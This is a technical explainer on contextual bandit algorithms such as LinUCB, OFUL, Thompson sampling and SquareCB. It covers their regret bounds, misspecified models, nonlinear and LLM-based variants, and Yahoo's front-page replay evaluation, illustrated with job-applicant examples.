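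The proof resembles an argument about a gambler who starts with wealth 1 and bets in every round that the noise will push the estimated coefficients in some direction u. Because the noise has mean zero whichever candidate comes next, the stakes can be set so that her expected wealth never exceeds 1. The probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The same bound holds when her wealth is averaged over normally distributed directions u. This average has a simple formula and is large whenever the accumulated noise is large relative to A. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated noise stays small relative to A in every round and every direction at once.

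It follows that the true coefficients lie, in all rounds simultaneously, in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(θ\* − θ̂)'A(θ\* − θ̂) ≤ β², where β = σ√( ln(det A / λᵈ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) + S√λ.

Here S is a known upper limit on the length of θ\*, and det A, the determinant, is the product of A's eigenvalues. If every feature vector has length at most 1, det A is at most (λ + t/d)ᵈ after t evaluations, so β grows like √(d ln t). The highest expected reward for a candidate x over all θ in the ellipsoid is x'θ̂ + β√(x'A⁻¹x), which is LinUCB's score with α = β. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

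With σ = ½, λ = S = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 evaluations, β is at most 4.6 for six features, about twice the α that Li and colleagues derived. For 100 features it can reach 11.8. If the evaluations were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, each candidate's width would be about 0.10. With α = 11.8, the bonus would still be 1.2, more than the whole range of possible rewards, so LinUCB would spend the entire budget mostly exploring.

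The assumption about the noise can also fail. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (Abélès, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of advertising, where what someone has recently been browsing affects whether they click for several rounds in a row. An interviewer's bad week would similarly affect several job interviews. The paper's version of LinUCB uses a wider ellipsoid and ignores the most recent rounds, whose noise may still be related to the next outcome. If the dependence decays exponentially over about τ rounds, its regret bound is roughly τ times the usual one.

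### From small widths to small regret

The regret bound for OFUL follows from the ellipsoid in four steps. Here w(x) is the width of candidate x, x(t) is the candidate chosen in round t, and x\* is the best one available in that round. The argument assumes that θ\* lies in the ellipsoid in every round, that α = β, and that λ is at least 1.

1. **The loss in a round is at most twice the bonus.** By the same argument as for UCB1, the best candidate's expected reward is at most the chosen candidate's score, x(t)'θ̂ + βw(x(t)). That score exceeds the chosen candidate's true value by at most 2βw(x(t)), so the round can lose no more than that.
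2. **Wide choices increase the determinant.** Adding xx' to A multiplies det A by 1 + w(x)². The logarithm of the determinant therefore rises by ln(1 + w(x)²), which is twice the information gained.
3. **The determinant can only grow so much.** Over T rounds, these increases add up to at most d ln(1 + T/(dλ)). As w² is at most 1, it is also at most 2 ln(1 + w²), so the squared widths of all the chosen candidates sum to at most 2d ln(1 + T/(dλ)).
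4. **A limit on the squares limits the sum.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T numbers whose squares sum to Q have a sum of at most √(TQ). The total regret is therefore at most 2β√( 2dT ln(1 + T/(dλ)) ).

LinUCB can choose a candidate much worse than the best one only when the width is large, and each such choice reduces the remaining uncertainty, which is limited. Since β grows like √(d ln T), the regret is of order d√T ln T.

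For six features and the values above, the formula gives a regret bound of 8,600 over 10,000 rounds, where the maximum possible regret is 10,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is 130,000, or 0.13 per round. A news site can reach a million rounds quickly, but most evaluation budgets are too small for that many. For those budgets, the theorem is useful mainly because it shows how regret depends on the number of features, the amount of noise and the size of α.

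Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also prove that if the best option's expected reward always exceeds the second best's by at least Δ, regret grows only like (ln T)²/Δ for a fixed number of features. This bound helps little with a large pool, where the top few candidates are usually almost equal and Δ is therefore small.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, though the limit depends on the set of candidates. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) studies a continuous set that fills an ellipsoid. For any algorithm, it constructs coefficients for which regret is at least of order σd√T, once T is large enough for the possible gains to exceed the noise. It also gives an algorithm that matches this limit up to a constant. The algorithm estimates the length of the coefficient vector, explores for a set period, then commits to the candidate with the best estimate.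 It uses no optimistic bonus, so optimism is sufficient for nearly optimal regret but not necessary.

When there are only K candidates in each round, the limit is lower. Chu and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order √(dT) if T is at least d². They divide the rounds into about d/2 groups, each with its own pair of features, one of which is very slightly better, so learning from one group doesn't help in the next. SupLinUCB matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features and 10,000 rounds, √(dT) is 1,000 and d√T is 10,000. A real pool of candidates is finite, so the smaller figure is the relevant limit, but the proof above establishes only the larger one for ordinary LinUCB.

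### When outcomes are only nearly linear

All these results assume that expected outcomes are exactly linear. Let ε be the largest error that the best linear model makes on any candidate. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm that eliminates arms in phases, with regret at most of order

√(dT ln(TK)) + εT√d ln T.

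The second term is proportional to T, apart from the logarithm, so the average loss no longer shrinks to zero. With 100 features and errors of at most 0.02, ε√d is 0.2 per round. The factor √d arises because small errors on the evaluated candidates can all shift the coefficients in the same direction, and their effects add up in the prediction for another candidate. This bound is tight up to logarithms when the number of arms is comparable to the number of rounds, as it often is with one-off candidates.

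A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this either. Lattimore and colleagues adapt a construction in which one candidate has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. The candidates' feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another. If θ equals the good candidate's feature vector, the model predicts exactly 1 for that candidate and nearly 0 for the rest. Such a θ exists whichever candidate is the good one, so the features don't indicate which it is. With a million candidates and 1,769 features, a linear model can be accurate to within 0.25 for every candidate, and finding the good one still takes half a million evaluations on average.

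Supervised learning does not have this problem when it is judged by average accuracy. If new candidates come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². But this guarantee holds only on average. Picking the candidates with the highest predictions tends to select those with large positive errors, so average accuracy does not protect supervised ranking either.

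The damage to LinUCB depends on how it is set up. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) states that LinUCB can match the bound of Lattimore and colleagues if it uses a modified confidence bonus. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) shows how the standard analysis depends on the ridge parameter λ. If λ is constant, the analysis produces a term that grows faster than T, so it guarantees nothing. Setting λ in proportion to Tε² makes that term grow in proportion to T, but this requires knowing ε, and people who have left out a feature rarely know how much it matters.

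Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that any algorithm with optimal regret under exact linearity must have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, in some problems where only a few arms deviate from the model. An algorithm that learns efficiently from features rules out arms without trying them, so it can wrongly rule out an arm that deviates from the model. They propose testing for linearity first and using UCB without features if the test rejects it. This is sensible for news articles, which can be shown many times, but it doesn't help with candidates who can each be evaluated only once, because an algorithm without features can learn nothing about them beforehand.

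Errors do less harm if they are small compared with the differences between candidates. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) analyses a version of SupLinUCB whose regret stops growing when the model's error ε is below roughly Δ/√d, where Δ is the best candidate's lead and d is the number of features. With 100 features, the errors must be less than about a tenth of that lead. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* allows larger errors for candidates that are further from the best, so the model can badly misjudge poor candidates provided it is accurate near the top.

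### Why a small α can still work

Li and colleagues wrote that their theoretical α might be too large in some applications and that tuning it could increase the total reward. The corrected theory requires an even larger α. If α is well below β, the true coefficients may lie outside the ellipsoid that LinUCB uses, so the best candidate's score may be lower than its true value, and step 1 of the proof fails.

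Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, prove that LinUCB can succeed anyway. Ignoring very slowly growing factors, they show that for any fixed α > 0 the regret is at most of order

(M/m) × ((α² + β²)/α) × √(dT).

Here β appears only in the analysis, not in the algorithm. The result requires exactly linear rewards and the same kind of noise as before. It also requires a fixed, continuous set of options that surrounds the origin and has a boundary that curves everywhere and has no corners. The ratio M/m measures how uneven the curvature is, and it equals 1 for balls and ellipsoids.

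The curvature makes LinUCB explore. When the options form a ball, any small change in the estimated coefficients moves the best option slightly, and even a small bonus moves it towards directions with little data. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that, as a result, the smallest eigenvalue of A, which measures how much data there is in the least explored direction, grows at least as fast as √t. The estimates therefore improve in every direction, whether or not the ellipsoid contains the true coefficients.

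At α = β, the new bound is of order d√(T ln T), which improves on the older analysis by a factor of √(ln T) but is still above the lower bound by the same factor. The remaining factor comes from the confidence ellipsoid, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lattimore that it can't be removed in general when data are chosen adaptively.

They also ran simulations on a ten-dimensional ball, with β = 20, 16,300 rounds and 48 runs for each α. Regret was lowest at α = β/4, about 40% below the regret at α = β, even though the ellipsoid did not contain the true coefficients in about three quarters of the rounds. The bound is about twice as large at β/4 as at β, so using it to choose between them would have favored the worse value. The theory therefore explains why a small α need not be disastrous, but it is a poor guide to which α is best.

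Without curvature, a small α can make LinUCB perform very badly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a counterexample on a diamond, where LinUCB's score is always highest at one of the four corners. The corners are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, −½), and the true coefficients are (¼, 1). The expected rewards are therefore ¼, −¼, ½ and −½, so the third corner is the best option.

Let λ = 1 and α = 3/16. At the start all predictions are 0, and LinUCB tries one of the first two options because their widths are 1 rather than ½. Either trial typically raises the first option's prediction to about 0.125, and more trials raise it towards 0.25. The third option's score remains 3/16 × ½ ≈ 0.094, because trials of the first two options give no information about the second coefficient. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1/8, then in at least 49% of runs LinUCB never tries the best option and loses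 at least ¼ in every round. With an α above ½, LinUCB would eventually try the third or fourth option, because their scores would stay at α/2, which is above ¼, while the first option's score approached ¼.

A finite pool of candidates resembles the diamond more than the ball, so the new theorem doesn't cover it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues claim only that curvature is sufficient for exploration, and other things can also produce it. They note that even greedy selection, with α = 0, has guarantees when contexts are diverse enough, as they may be on a news site with many kinds of visitor. When each candidate leaves the pool after evaluation, LinUCB can't choose the same person repeatedly, but it can still keep choosing the same type of person. If the pool contains a thousand salespeople with decent predictions and ten programmers the employer knows nothing about, LinUCB with a small α may use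 up the whole budget before interviewing any programmers.

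## How is uncertainty computed when outcomes are not linear in the features?

Several successors of LinUCB also score each candidate by adding a multiple of a confidence width to a prediction, but compute both from a nonlinear model. Thompson sampling replaces the added width with a random draw, and SquareCB doesn't use a width.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

In the example with three applicants, the linear model predicted a success rate of −0.168 for Q. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, rule out such predictions by assuming that

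E[ r | x ] = g(x'θ\*),

where g is an increasing function called the link. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual link is the logistic function g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Their algorithm, UCB-GLM, works as follows:

1. For the first τ rounds, choose arms at random, so that A, here the sum of xx' without a ridge penalty, has an inverse.
2. After that, in each round, find the coefficients θ̂ for which Σ (rᵢ − g(xᵢ'θ̂))xᵢ = 0. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate.
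3. Choose the arm with the highest x'θ̂ + α√(x'A⁻¹x).

With the logistic link, this score is in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A bonus of 1 raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to only 5.3%. Candidates rank the same by log-odds as by probability because g is increasing. If skipping has a known value c, the score must exceed ln(c/(1 − c)) rather than c. Step 2 has no closed form for the logistic link, so the algorithm must keep the old observations and solve the equation numerically.

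The width is still LinUCB's, and it overstates what rare outcomes teach. In likelihood theory, the information from an observation is proportional to the slope of g, which for the logistic link is p(1 − p). An observation at p = 2% is therefore worth about a thirteenth of one at 50%, yet both add the same xx' to A. UCB-GLM compensates by dividing α by κ, the smallest slope near the true coefficients:

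α = (σ/κ) √( (d/2) ln(1 + 2T/d) + ln(1/δ) ).

With six features, 10,000 rounds, σ = ½ and δ = 0.05, α is about 10 if κ is 0.25, its largest possible value, and about 130 if κ is 0.0196, the slope at 2%. A bonus of that size would outweigh any prediction, so α needs tuning in practice here too. The regret bound is of order d√T/κ, ignoring logarithms. As with SupLinUCB, a more complicated version that separates the data improves the order to √(dT) when the number of arms is fixed. Economists have also tested UCB-GLM on job applications.

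A logistic link function keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but the model still assumes that the effects of the features add up, now in log-odds. If experience in sales and experience in programming each help but the combination doesn't, UCB-GLM tends to overestimate candidates who have both, much as LinUCB does.

### Kernels

A kernel k(x, u) states how similar the expected outcomes of candidates x and u are likely to be. A Gaussian process turns this into a prior distribution over functions, in which similar candidates have correlated expected outcomes. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use it in an algorithm called GP-UCB. After n evaluations with outcomes y,

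prediction = k(x)'(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

width² = k(x, x) − k(x)'(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the n evaluated candidates, K contains the similarities among those candidates, and σ² is the noise variance. GP-UCB chooses the candidate with the highest prediction plus √β times the width. Valko, Korda and colleagues (2013), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits*, reached nearly the same algorithm by rewriting LinUCB's ridge regression in terms of similarities. This algorithm is LinUCB when k(x, u) = x'u. With this k and σ² = 1, the formulas give P a prediction of 0.60 and a width of 0.447 after the four sales interviews, as before.

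Other kernels can correct the false confidence in the earlier example, where LinUCB predicted 0.83 for R with a width of 0.10 after interviews with 100 salespeople and 100 programmers. One such kernel, k(x, u) = exp(−‖x − u‖²/(2ℓ²)), makes similarity fall with distance. With a length scale ℓ of 0.5, the width for R is 0.87, close to its maximum of 1, because nobody like R has been interviewed. The prediction drops to 0.38 because the prior pulls it towards 0.

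But the result depends on ℓ. At ℓ = 5, the kernel treats all candidates as similar, and R's width is 0.09, slightly less than LinUCB's. The kernel replaces the assumption of linearity with an assumption about how quickly outcomes change from one kind of candidate to another, and 200 interviews at two points provide little evidence about how quickly they do.

Srinivas and colleagues bound regret by a quantity of order √(Tβγ), where γ is the most information that T evaluations could provide about the function. For the distance-based kernel, this gives √(T(ln T)^(d+1)), which they describe as a weak dependence on the number of features, d. For six features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 237,000 before constants, more than twenty times the largest possible loss. A small budget does make the calculation easy, even at a thousand evaluations, because K has one row per evaluation regardless of the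 number of features.

### Neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features, but it doesn't produce a width for its predictions. The neural-linear method runs a Bayesian linear regression on the output of the network's last hidden layer, z(x). The regression gives a prediction and a width in the usual way, with z(x) in place of x. The regression can update after every outcome, while the network retrains only occasionally.

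*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared neural-linear with many other ways of approximating a network's uncertainty. No method was best on every test, but neural-linear was robust and easy to tune. Several methods that work well in supervised learning did worse, including variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the network's weights. These methods learn the features and the uncertainty together, and a bandit has to act before either has converged.

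The neural-linear width does not account for errors in the learned features. If the network has learned to map two different candidates to the same z, they get the same width, even if all the evaluations so far went to candidates like the first.

NeuralUCB includes all the weights. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, use as features the gradient φ(x), which records how much the prediction f(x) would change if each weight changed slightly. The score is

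f(x) + γ√( φ(x)'Z⁻¹φ(x)/m ),

where m is the number of units per layer, γ sets the amount of exploration, and Z starts at λI and adds φφ'/m after each choice. For a linear model x'θ, the gradient with respect to θ is simply x, so this generalises LinUCB's width. The regret bound is of order d̃√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension that can be far smaller than the number of weights.

The proof requires a network too wide to build. Its width m must grow like T⁴K⁴, which exceeds 10²¹ units per layer for 10,000 rounds and 20 arms. The matrix Z is also large. For a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, which has 12,100 weights, Z takes about 1.2 gigabytes. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) returns to using only the last layer, which takes less computation, and gives the first proof that a neural-linear scheme converges.

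### A random draw instead of a bonus

Linear Thompson sampling uses the same A and θ̂ as LinUCB. In each round it draws one coefficient vector θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²A⁻¹, then chooses the candidate with the highest x'θ̃. The method explores because poorly known coefficients vary a lot between draws.

Before R's interview, with A = diag(5, 1), θ̂ = (0.6, 0) and v = 1, Thompson sampling chooses P with probability 0.61, R with probability 0.26 and Q with probability 0.13. LinUCB with α = 1 always chooses R. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* that, when the options are discrete, Thompson sampling's choice probabilities are the posterior probabilities that each option is the best.

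If the employer records these probabilities, she can later estimate how a different selection rule would have done. She divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it, so an interview with Q counts 1/0.13 ≈ 7.7 times. When one of k arms is chosen uniformly, this is the same as multiplying by k. Under LinUCB, P and Q had no chance of an interview in that round, so their outcomes could not have been observed and no weighting can make up for that.

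There is usually no formula for the probabilities, so the employer has to estimate them by repeating the draw many times and counting the results before updating A. A thousand draws estimate Q's 13% to within about one percentage point, but they will often miss a candidate whose probability is 0.1%. Because the draw is random, the same data can also lead to different choices, which makes individual decisions harder to explain.

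### What Thompson sampling guarantees

The guarantees depend heavily on v. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) sets v = σ√(9d ln(T/δ)). With six features and the values used earlier, v is 12.8, while OFUL's β is at most 4.6. Ignoring logarithms of T, the paper's regret bound is the smaller of d^(3/2)√T and d√(T ln K), while OFUL's is d√T. With 100 features, the first expression is ten times OFUL's bound, but for a pool of 1,000 candidates the second is only about 2.6 times OFUL's.

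Without the extra width, Thompson sampling has a regret of order d√T on average over problems drawn from the prior it assumes. According to *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026), a vague prior mainly adds a one-time regret equivalent to about d very bad choices. That hardly matters over a million rounds, but with 100 features it could use up much of a budget of 200 evaluations.

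Some cases are much worse than the average. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs problems in which the algorithm must repeatedly choose between an option with a known reward of 0 and a better option. The better option's features line up with the errors in θ̂, so its predicted reward is far too low. LinUCB's bonus would always raise the better option's score, but Thompson sampling's random draw in many dimensions seldom points in the direction that would correct the error. The algorithm learns nothing from choosing the reward of 0, so it faces the same choice in the next round. This can continue for a number of rounds exponential in d, even when outcomes are less noisy than the algorithm assumes.

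The option worth 0 behaves exactly like "skip". Real candidates are unlikely to match the algorithm's errors so closely, but one underrated type of applicant could keep arriving. The construction is a reason to be cautious about using plain Thompson sampling on a stream.

Widening the draws isn't always necessary. In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) prove that Thompson sampling without widening has regret of order d√T ln T when the options form a smoothly curved set around the origin, such as a ball. This result doesn't cover a finite pool of candidates, and neither does the similar result for small values of α in LinUCB. Jaiswal and colleagues show that widening the draws amounts to counting each observation as a fraction of one. When that fraction is proportional to 1/d, they prove a lower bound on regret of order d^(3/2)√T,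 so the additional √d comes from the widening itself and not from a weakness in the earlier proofs.

Thompson sampling also works with Gaussian processes, where its regret bounds have the same order as those of GP-UCB, according to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020).

### Exploring without a confidence width

SquareCB needs only predictions. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, combine any suitable regression method with a rule that Abe and Long had proposed in 1999, now known as inverse-gap weighting. Let b be the arm with the highest predicted reward ŷ. Every other arm a gets the probability

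p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ(ŷ(b) − ŷ(a)) ),

and b gets the rest. (Foster and Rakhlin state the rule for losses, so their b has the lowest prediction.) With predictions of 0.6 for P, 0.36 for R and 0 for Q, and γ = 10, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. With γ = 100 they are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.02. Anyone who wants to reweight the data later can read the exact probabilities off the formula.

The proof shows that in each round the expected regret is at most

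2K/γ + (γ/4) × the expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen arm.

SquareCB loses little when its predictions are accurate. An arm whose prediction is badly wrong still has some chance of being selected, and observing its outcome corrects the regression. With a well-chosen γ, the total regret over T rounds is of order √(KT × E), where E is the regression method's total excess squared error. For linear models, E can be as low as d ln(T/d).

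The regression method has to predict well on whatever sequence of candidates SquareCB's own choices produce, which is a stronger requirement than good accuracy on a random test set. If it does, SquareCB can use models for which nobody knows how to compute a reliable width. However, SquareCB explores less selectively than LinUCB, because two candidates with the same prediction get the same probability of being chosen, even if one resembles a thousand past candidates and the other resembles none.

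The factor √K makes the guarantee useless for a large pool. With 1,000 candidates and a budget of 200, √(KT) is 447, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The method is much more attractive on a stream, where the choice is to evaluate or skip each candidate, so K is 2. If a candidate's prediction is 0.1 below the value of skipping and γ is 50, SquareCB still evaluates it with probability 1/7. SquareCB therefore keeps evaluating some candidates of a type that looked poor by chance, whereas LinUCB with a fixed α could skip that type forever.

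Model error also matters less when there are few arms. If the best available model is wrong by up to ε, Foster and Rakhlin's bound grows by a term of order ε√K per round, compared with ε√d in the linear theory. For two arms, 100 features and ε = 0.02, these terms are 0.03 and 0.2, ignoring constants. However, their choice of γ requires knowing ε.

### When the context is text

Job applications and AI answers consist largely of text. One option is to run LinUCB on an embedding of the text, a vector that a separate model computes so that similar texts have similar vectors. Another is to ask a large language model (LLM) directly. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) describes several 2025 attempts at the second option. Monea and colleagues put past choices and rewards in the prompt and made the LLM explore by randomly leaving some of them out. Sun and colleagues used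 an LLM only to predict rewards, inside a standard bandit algorithm. Chen and colleagues started with an LLM's choices and gradually switched to an ordinary bandit.

Berdica and colleagues' own algorithm, LLMP-UCB, estimates uncertainty by prompting the LLM to predict each arm's reward several times. The prompt stays the same, and a sampling temperature of 0.6 makes the answers vary. Each arm's score is the mean of its answers plus β times their standard deviation, with β = 1 throughout. A joint version covers all the arms in one prompt.

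This standard deviation is a much weaker basis for exploration than LinUCB's width. It mixes uncertainty about the expected reward with the randomness of the LLM's sampling, and it may not shrink as evidence accumulates. If the LLM gives the same wrong answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and there is no exploration bonus.

They compared the algorithms on a synthetic film-recommendation task with six ways of generating rewards. The table gives average cumulative regret over five runs, so lower is better.

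| Source of the reward | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | LLM picks the arm | LLMP-UCB | LLMP-UCB, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | **2.6** |
| Score given by an LLM | 43.2 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 40.0 | **35.6** |
| Linear in numbers | **36.6** | 54.0 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| Polynomial in numbers | 351.9 | 317.1 | **302.7** | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Piecewise linear in numbers | 181.6 | 152.8 | 346.6 | **150.0** | **150.0** |
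| Sines and exponentials | **23.0** | 72.9 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

The joint version clearly wins only in the first row, where the next best method, a Gaussian-process bandit, had a regret of 8.2. In the second row it beats LinUCB by about one standard deviation, and the rewards it was predicting also came from an LLM. LinUCB did best on one of the strongly non-linear rewards, so non-linearity alone is a poor reason to use an LLM.

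In the other tests, which used real text, the algorithms had to assign bank customers' messages to one of 77 categories, or questions to one of 6 or 50, and learned only whether each choice was right. Numerical bandits on embeddings often matched or beat the LLM-based methods at a fraction of the cost. The joint version was competitive with 6 categories but did badly with 77, many of which were very similar. The LLMs were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both small models from 2024. Current models might therefore do better, but the difference in cost would remain.

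The length of the embedding also affected how LinUCB learned. With 2 to 16 dimensions, it learned quickly but levelled off at a low accuracy. Longer embeddings, with up to 768 dimensions, slowed learning but led to higher final accuracy. Berdica and colleagues call embedding length a way to control exploration, but unlike α, it also changes what the model can represent. A short embedding may be the better choice for a small budget, despite its lower final accuracy.

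They recommend an LLM when the reward depends on a judgement about the text that similarity between embeddings can't capture. If it is unclear whether it does, they suggest running LinUCB with embeddings of several lengths and dropping the LLM if LinUCB comes close to its accuracy with short or medium embeddings. This is easy on a benchmark where all the answers are known. With a real evaluation budget, each run needs its own outcomes, unless past data with recorded choice probabilities can replace them.

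## How much has LinUCB gained in practice?

In its first published test, on logs from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy rule that ignored features. Most of that gain came from using features, and little from the exploration bonus. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, the best version of LinUCB got 20% more clicks than ε-greedy, and about half of that gain came from better exploration. Three applications published in 2026 also report gains, but their arms are tools or strategies rather than candidates awaiting evaluation.

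### The Yahoo front-page test

The Today Module was the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. Editors refreshed its pool of articles every hour, and one article at a time got the large picture and headline. In May 2009, Yahoo showed a sample of visitors a random article from the pool there and recorded whether they clicked. Li and colleagues used the log from 1 May, about 4.7 million events, to choose ε or α for each algorithm. They then compared the algorithms on about 36 million events from 3 to 9 May.

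Yahoo had more than 1,000 raw features for each visitor, including age, gender, location and past activity on its sites. Li and colleagues reduced these to the six features described earlier. They fitted a logistic regression to data from September 2008, when some visitors were shown articles at random, and then sorted visitors with similar tastes into the five groups. So although LinUCB began with no data on the articles, its features drew on an earlier round of random exploration. People who start spending an evaluation budget with no earlier data don't have that advantage.

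Each algorithm has two click rates, one for each bucket of traffic. In the learning bucket, a small share of the traffic, the algorithm explores and updates its estimates. In the deployment bucket, which would hold most visitors, the site always shows the article with the highest current estimate. Li and colleagues considered the deployment click rate more important for Yahoo. For an evaluation budget, the learning click rate is often the better guide, because each interview is used both to find a good applicant and to learn about the next one.

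### How replay tests an algorithm on old data

The log contains each visitor's response to one article and nothing about the others. Replay therefore uses only the events in which the algorithm agrees with the log:

1. Take the next event and give the algorithm the visitor's features and the pool of articles, but not the article shown or the result.
2. Let the algorithm choose an article.
3. If the visitor saw that same article, reveal whether they clicked, count the event and let the algorithm update.
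4. If the visitor saw a different article, discard the event and leave the algorithm unchanged.
5. Stop after T counted events and divide the number of clicks by T.

This gives an unbiased estimate because Yahoo picked the articles at random. With K articles in the pool, the chance of a match is 1/K, whoever the visitor is and whether or not they would click. The counted events are therefore a random sample of visitors, and any sequence of visitors, choices and clicks is as likely in replay as on the live site. If editors had instead shown sports articles mainly to sports fans, an algorithm that recommended sports to everybody would have matched mostly on fans, and its estimated click rate would have been too high.

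The drawback is that replay needs KT logged events, on average, to yield T usable ones, where K is the size of the pool. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), reports a pool of about 20 articles in November 2009. If the pool was the same size in May, the 36 million events yielded about 1.8 million usable ones. Replay is impractical for a pool of 1,000 job applicants, because only one random interview in 1,000 would match the tested algorithm's choice. It works much better when candidates arrive in a stream, because half of the past decisions would match if each had been a coin flip between evaluating and skipping.

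### What features, exploration and sharing each contributed

The table gives click rates relative to random choice, so 1.795 means a click rate 79.5% higher than random choice. Disjoint models give each article its own coefficients, and hybrid models add coefficients that all articles share.

| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data | Learning, 1% of data |
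|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 | 1.220 |
| ε-greedy, five user groups | 1.742 | 1.446 | 1.245 | 1.072 |
| UCB, five user groups | 1.781 | **1.677** | 1.398 | 1.250 |
| ε-greedy, disjoint | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| LinUCB, disjoint | **1.795** | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
| ε-greedy, hybrid | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
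| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.663 | **1.482** | **1.446** |

With all the data, adding features to ε-greedy raised its deployment rate by 10.8%, from 1.596 to 1.769. Replacing ε-greedy's random exploration with LinUCB's bonus added another 1.5%. Without features, the two kinds of exploration did equally well. There was little room for improvement, because even if each article's overall click rate had been known in advance, always showing everybody the best one would have scored 1.615.

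LinUCB also did little better than a much simpler method, which ran a separate copy of UCB in each of the five user groups and scored 1.781. Li and colleagues attribute this to the user features, which for most visitors did little more than identify a group. About 85% of visitors had a closeness of more than 0.5 to one group, on a scale where the five values sum to 1. If the features had only identified the group, the regression would have added nothing except the constant.

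The 1% condition was meant to imitate a site with many more articles and the same number of visitors. In this condition, features alone added only 2.3% to ε-greedy's deployment rate, since the model had to learn six coefficients for each article from very little data. Sharing coefficients between articles added 6.3%, and guided exploration a further 10.4%. The gain from exploration was similar, between 9.5% and 10.4%, whether the model had no features, disjoint features or hybrid ones. The 6.3% gain can't be attributed to sharing alone, because the hybrid model also had information about the articles' topics that the disjoint model lacked.

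Sharing helped even more in the learning bucket. With 1% of the data, hybrid LinUCB scored 1.446 there, 21% above disjoint LinUCB, which scored 1.197, slightly below UCB without any features. The hybrid's lead was also 21% with 5% of the data. In the deployment bucket, its lead fell from 7% with 1% of the data to 1% with 5%.

Part of LinUCB's 24% lead over ε-greedy in the learning bucket may reflect how Li and colleagues tuned ε-greedy. If ε-greedy earned its deployment rate of 1.596 whenever it exploited and 1 whenever it explored, its learning-bucket rate of 1.326 implies an ε of about 0.45. That much random exploration is sensible if most visitors are in the deployment bucket but wasteful if every choice counts.

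Even the 1% condition used far more data than most evaluation budgets allow. It had about 18,000 observations, from 1.8 million usable events, and an employer who interviews 200 people has about a hundredth as many.

### How reliable are the Yahoo figures?

Each number in the table comes from a single run. Li and colleagues argued that they had enough data for single runs to be reliable. The follow-up paper gives a rough measure of the noise, based on 100 runs of each of three algorithms on random halves of one day's log. The standard deviation of the click rate was 2.4% of the mean for ε-greedy, 1.4% for UCB and 1.1% for LinUCB. Each run had roughly 100,000 usable events. The test week had about 18 times as many, so the errors in its results should be around a quarter as large. The 100 runs reused the same visitors, though, so these standard deviations understate the variation between fresh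 samples.

On these figures, the 12.5% gain is far too large to be chance, but the 0.8% difference between disjoint LinUCB and UCB in five groups could easily be chance. In the original results, hybrid LinUCB also had a higher deployment rate with 20% of the data (1.708) than with 30% (1.691). Extra data shouldn't make an algorithm worse, so differences of about 1% mean little here.

A single long run can also be unreliable. The follow-up paper gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of two arms according to the first visitor's features and never switches. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the algorithm's expected reward is 0.5 per round, but each run averages either 0 or 1, however long it is. Evaluating an algorithm that can get stuck on a bad arm, as LinUCB can with a small α, therefore takes several runs.

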